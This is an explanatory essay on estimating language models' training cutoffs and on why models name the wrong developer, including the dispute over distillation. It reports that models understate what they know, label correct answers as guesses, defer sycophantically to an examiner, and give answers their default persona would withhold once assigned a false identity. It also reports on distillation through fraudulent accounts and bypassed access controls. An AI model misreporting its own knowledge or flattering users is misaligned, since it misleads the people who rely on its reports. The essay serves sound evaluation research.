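Perplexity shows which version of a text the network predicts best, but that version can be years older than the latest one in its training data. Measuring perplexity also requires the network's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models. Researchers now estimate these models' cutoffs by asking them about events, as LLMLagBench does. For base models with open weights, a test based on verb tense gives more accurate estimates.

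### "In 1960 there…"

If someone starts a sentence with "In 1960 there", the next word is likely to be "was" or "were". After "In 2045 there", "will" is more likely. The verb depends on when the sentence is written, so a network trained on people's writing should change tense around the time its training data ends.

Van Adrichem and colleagues give a base model the words "In [year] there" for a range of years. For each year they add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" and compare them with the total for "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the past tense is less likely is the year that the model implicitly treats as current. Suppose that the past tense gets 0.97 for 1960, 0.52 for 2022 and 0.41 for 2023, while the other verbs get 0.01, 0.40 and 0.50. The model's implied year is then 2023. (These numbers are invented.)

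Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the year of the training cutoff by ten months on average. Perplexity dating was off by 2.71 years on the same models, though it was designed to find the best-learned version of a text, not the end of the data. Five of the models had cutoffs in 2020 and eight in 2023, so guessing 2023 every time would have given an average error of only 14 months. Still, the test separated the two groups, dating all five older models to 2019 or 2020 and all eight newer ones to 2021 or later.

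The implied year seems to come from patterns in the pretraining text. OLMo2's training had two stages, and its implied year moved forward by two years when the second began. A count of which verbs followed the phrase in each stage's data showed a similar shift.

The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo2 1B to take the current year from its system prompt and tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the year, the model gave the one in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time. For example, when the prompt stated that it was 2223, the model gave that year when asked, but its verbs still changed tense at 2023.

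These results suggest that the stated year and the implied year depend on separate mechanisms. Editing the weights gave stronger evidence, because it could change either year without the other. One kind of edit moved the implied year to within six years of the target in all eight tests, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Another kind made the model state the target year every time, but the implied year stayed between 2020 and 2023.

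The activations fit this account. In OLMo2 7B, the choice of tense depended on a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year. When the researchers replaced the value along that direction with the value from a sentence about a different year, the verb usually changed to suit the new year. They found no comparable location for the year the model states when asked, because the parts of the network that mattered varied with the wording of the question, but one could still exist.

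The separation is less complete in some other models. In Qwen3.5 27B, the prompt set the stated year every time and the implied year 53% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, it changed the implied year more often (40%) than the stated one (23%).

The experiments are about the current year, which a model can distinguish from its training cutoff. But they show that a fluent, consistent answer about the date can follow the year in a prompt or the years in the fine-tuning examples, and need not draw on what the network learned about time in pretraining. Similarly, a Darwin prompt can change what a model says about the aether without much change in its activations.

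### Models released in 2026

*FinCutBench* measures the cutoffs of recent commercial models by making them choose one of four answers, so they can't refuse. It has 200 questions about Chinese and American finance for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fits each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts at a high level, declines steadily and ends at a low level. It defines the cutoff as the first month at the low level.

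| Model | Release | Developer's date | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | None found | June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | None found | March 2026 |

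Harder questions don't explain the declines. Sol's accuracy fell by 47 percentage points between the first and last four months of its test period, while the accuracy of older Qwen models, which could not have known any of the answers, fell by about 3 points on the same questions.

OpenAI's dates look too early, but this depends partly on how a cutoff is defined. Sol's decline began in November 2025 and ended in June 2026, so OpenAI's date falls in the middle of it. A single date can't describe such a gradual decline, and the timing also varies by subject. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 for market movements, in June for industry news and in August for economic policy.

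The researchers did not ask these models for their own cutoff dates, but they did test how often the models would admit to knowing something recent. They repeated the questions for January to September 2026 with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Astra had answered 53.8% correctly when it had to choose. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random among four, it knew about

(0.538 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 38%

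of them. With the extra option, it answered only 3.6% of the questions and got nearly all of those right. By this estimate, it declined to answer about nine in ten of the questions it knew. LLMLagBench, which invites models to say that they don't know, would probably date Astra's cutoff too early.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared claims and knowledge more directly, using 2,226 facts about American share prices, interest rates and other economic figures. They estimated when each model's accuracy fell halfway from its 2015–2020 level to chance, and when the model stopped claiming to know the answers. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy reached the halfway point in mid-2021, but the model kept claiming to know the answers until early 2023. LLMLagBench had put the last drop in the same model's accuracy in September 2023, over two years after that halfway point.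 A measured cutoff therefore applies only to the kind of fact tested. A model may know who won last year's elections but have forgotten, or never properly learned, last year's exchange rates.

GPT-5's dates agree much better. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both fell after the third quarter of 2024, OpenAI gives the cutoff as September 2024, and the model itself gave October. But its claims about individual facts from before then were unreliable. In one test, each possible answer came in two versions, one claiming knowledge and one admitting to a guess. GPT-5 chose a "guess" version for 46% of the facts from its measured period of knowledge. When Qian and colleagues asked for those facts without the claims, it chose the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 33% for facts after the cutoff. For example, it labeled its answer for Intel's share price at the end of January 2021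 a guess, but the answer, $55.51, was exactly right.

Some of these denials may be honest. Recognising $55.51 among four prices is easier than recalling it, and if one option is more familiar to a model than the others, "a guess" may be the best description it can give of its choice.

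## Models that name the wrong maker

Assistants can be wrong about who built them as well as how recent their information is. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 replied to "hi" by introducing itself as Claude, from Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT when asked its name in Chinese. When asked in Chinese which company had developed it, it said DeepSeek.

The forum post *Some models don't identify with their official name* surveyed 102 models with no system prompt. Each model gave 56 replies to questions and greetings in English and Chinese. The post gives both 36 and 38 as the number of models that identified themselves as a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time and Kimi K2.5 39%, but the fifth-highest rate was only 16%. Sonnet 4.6 and several Qwen models gave wrong names only in Chinese. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used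 other methods, found that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer.

### Copies of other models?

Users noticed such answers years ago. Google's Gemini Pro identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin, and Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek denied that Spark was a repackaged ChatGPT and blamed training data that many companies share for the answer.

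In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) defined identity confusion as a model incorrectly identifying itself as a different model, or referring to itself as though it were one. Their six types include naming the wrong creator, linking to another company's service and claiming abilities the model lacks. They tested 27 models with questions from a set of 77, and stopped testing a model once it showed any confusion. Seven models showed confusion, most often by naming the wrong creator.

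To find out whether the confused models were copies, the researchers compared their answers with those of the models they claimed to be. They counted how often each part of speech appeared and measured the distance between two models as

*d* = √ Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the two models' frequencies for part of speech *i*. Two sizes of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart, and versions of the same model were generally close. The confused models differed significantly from the models they named, so Li and colleagues concluded that the cause was hallucination and not copying.

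This is reasonable evidence against simple rebranding. If Spark had passed users' questions to ChatGPT, the answers should have had ChatGPT's mix of nouns and verbs. But a network that learned from some of ChatGPT's answers could still have a different mix, so the test can't rule out training on another model's outputs. Calling the error a hallucination also doesn't explain why so many models hallucinate the same few names.

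### Four possible causes

A network has no record of its maker, just as it has none of its cutoff date. Unless developers add examples that give the right name, the assistant's answer must have another source. The table lists what we would expect to see from each of four possible causes, inferred from how each would work.

| Cause | Across languages | Across repeated samples | Base and post-trained versions |
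|---|---|---|---|
| Web text full of chatbot transcripts | The assistants best known in each language | Several names, mostly famous ones | Wrong names already appear in the base model |
| Training on another model's outputs | The same name in every language that the training affected | One name, more often than its fame would explain | Wrong names increase in post-training, if that is when developers used the outputs |
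| No system prompt | No particular name in any language | Errors fall once a prompt supplies the name | Either version can err, but identity training can prevent it |
| Role-play | The name that the scene suggests, in any language | Steady within a scene, different in another | Either version can play the part |

Some of the wrong names come from web text. The forum post *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that the pretraining data for the open model OLMo 3 mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. In a plain dialogue format, the 32-billion-parameter base model identified itself as a GPT model in 25.6% of replies, as Claude and DeepSeek in 4.0% each, and as Gemini in 2.3%.

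This cause would also explain why some errors depend on language. Sonnet 4.6 gave two different names in answer to two Chinese questions, which a mixture of web text explains more easily than a single teacher model does. On the day of its release in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes called itself Qwen in Chinese, and a commentator claimed that Anthropic had trained it on Qwen's outputs. Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen*, thought the more likely cause was a mix of contaminated training data and sensitivity to wording. Some users may also have used an intermediary that sent their questions to another model instead of Claude.

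Experiments suggest that training on another model's outputs can also change the name a model gives itself, even if the outputs never mention the new name. The study behind the OLMo figures collected answers from several models to 1,000 everyday requests, removed any that mentioned AI models or companies, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. After training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, OLMo identified itself as Claude in 52.8% of replies, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers to the same requests. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

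Style seems to be the main reason. The experimenters had another model rewrite Sonnet's answers in "caveman" language ("Brazil have many cities") and repeated the training on three models. The effect almost disappeared in two of them and fell by a little more than half in DeepSeek-V3.1. Networks probably learn both Claude's style and the name that goes with it from web text, so fine-tuning on the style also brings out the name, as the persona selection model would predict. One Qwen model trained on Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that people have written more about.

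The first two causes therefore work together, which makes them harder to separate by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. Fine-tuning OLMo on answers written entirely by humans raised its GPT claims from 25.6% to 45.5%, so an increase during post-training does not by itself show that developers used another model's outputs.

A missing system prompt doesn't itself favor any name, but it lets the other causes affect which name a model gives. The model may still answer correctly. In tests described in the forum post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 gave its own name in all ten runs with an empty prompt, while Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten.

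A question can lead a model into role-play by supplying a name for it to adopt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash typically said yes when asked through its API whether it was Claude, and occasionally specified Claude 3 Opus.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used more elaborate scenes. In one, the user is a detective in a low-budget film who wants to know which organisation to "dramatically point at" as the model's maker. Across a set of indirect questions like this one, MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4 nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B almost never did. Krishna and Jain tried to separate direct claims from hedged or fictional ones, but a manual check showed that their automated judge did this inconsistently, so some of the 82% may be fiction that the prompt invited.

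### How far "I am Claude" moves the odds

We can use the fine-tuning experiment to roughly test the inference that a model that says "I am Claude" was trained on Claude's outputs. To get the likelihood ratio, we divide the probability that a model says this after such training by the probability that it says this without such training.

| Model and claimed identity | After training on that family's answers | After training on human answers | Ratio |
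|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B, Claude | 52.8% | 2.8% | 19 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, Claude | 40.3% | 4.0% | 10 |
| OLMo 3 32B, GPT | 70.5% | 45.5% | 1.5 |

A claim to be a GPT model is almost worthless as evidence, because OLMo often makes it anyway. A claim to be Claude looks much stronger, but only for the one base model tested, where a ratio of 19 would turn even odds into 95%. The experimenters fine-tuned that model in two known ways, with a single training run for each. The post-trained Nemotron models hardly changed after similar fine-tuning, so their ratio would be close to 1. For a commercial model, nobody outside the company knows what the second column should contain. If its pretraining data included many of Claude's conversations from the web, the model might often call itself Claude without deliberate training on Claude's outputs.

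Even a high ratio would support only a modest conclusion. A thousand ordinary answers were enough to change the name, so we can't tell from "I am Claude" whether a company collected millions of Claude's replies or its fine-tuning data happened to include a few. If the name a model gives showed whose outputs it was trained on, it would also follow that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.6 on DeepSeek's.

Repeating the question adds less evidence than it seems to. Kimi K3's four claims to be Claude came on 17 July 2026, the day after its release. When the same testers tried again on 20 July, it made no such claim in 40 replies, and they suspect Moonshot had changed something on its servers. In a separate study, Ryan Greenblatt found no claims to be Claude in 48 replies each from a Qwen and a GPT model, but most of K3's claims came from a single wording of the question. Four answers to the same wording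 may share one cause, so an examiner can't multiply by the ratio once for each answer.

More specific details may help, but they need the same scrutiny. When Greenblatt wrote the start of K3's reply, K3 completed it with dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models never use these names for themselves, so K3 probably didn't learn them from Claude's descriptions of itself. Such names appear in code that calls Claude, so K3 could have learned them there.

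K3 also wrote less like Claude than its claims would suggest. In one set of tests, Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" to introduce honest answers in 88% of its replies, K3 in 11%, and GPT-5.2 in none. The testers chose these phrases by hand, so the comparison is exploratory. Still, if fine-tuning on Claude's style had produced K3's wrong name, we would expect more of that style.

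### Evidence in the distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude's outputs to build competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

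Some journalists have treated a model's wrong name for itself as evidence of where its training data came from. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes Kimi K2.5's claims to be Claude as a signal that Moonshot had trained it on data from Anthropic. Anthropic's accusation relied instead on IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. For example, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

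According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who cited "information" that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation. Kratsios wrote that the platform switched between access methods to avoid detection.

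This evidence bears much more directly on the accusation than what a model calls itself, because it concerns the collection of the outputs. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's records or the government's information, and the records show only that someone collected Claude's answers, not which answers were used to train which model.

None of the three companies had responded publicly to the February accusation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. After the accusation about K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, an introduction to a translation of the statement, calls it the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations against Moonshot.

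### Why a correct name is weak evidence too

A developer can train a model to give the right name whatever else went into its training data. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it gave the same answer to every question about its identity, that it was iFlytek Spark, developed by iFlytek. This shows that the training worked. But a model trained this way will give its own name whether or not it also learned from ChatGPT's answers, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

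The same problem affects comparisons between versions. In Krishna and Jain's tests, direct claims of a wrong identity fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. They suspect the developers strengthened identity training in the later models. These drops are not evidence that the later versions learned less from other companies' models.

A correct name is more useful when the developer isn't trying to hide it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used models' answers to work out which companies had entered anonymous models in a public ranking. One entry, "enigma", identified itself in 220 responses, with answers such as "I am a large language model, trained by Google." Google is the most likely maker, but a model trained on Gemini's answers might produce the same sentence.

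A hidden system prompt can also supply the name. The survey of 102 models excluded 25 others because every service offering them added hidden instructions. In the tests with GLM and Kimi, a single line assigning another model's identity made the model give that name at least 90% of the time in 29 of 38 combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its name as Kimi in all ten runs when told "You are Kimi."

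This also makes a model's corrections hard to interpret. Qwen3.5 Plus had claimed to come from Google, but when the examiner suggested its real name, it replied "You're absolutely right" and identified itself as Qwen3.5. That might mean the network had encoded the right answer. To find out, the examiner would have to suggest a false name and see whether the model accepted that too.

Assigning a network a false name can help an examiner find out what it knows about other subjects, even though the name is no evidence of who made it. With no system prompt, GLM 5.2 gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on sensitive Chinese topics. Telling it that it was Claude raised this to 85%, bringing out answers that the default assistant usually withheld. Describing its developer as a Western company also raised the rate, to 62–81%, while describing the developer as a Beijing-based company produced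 27%.
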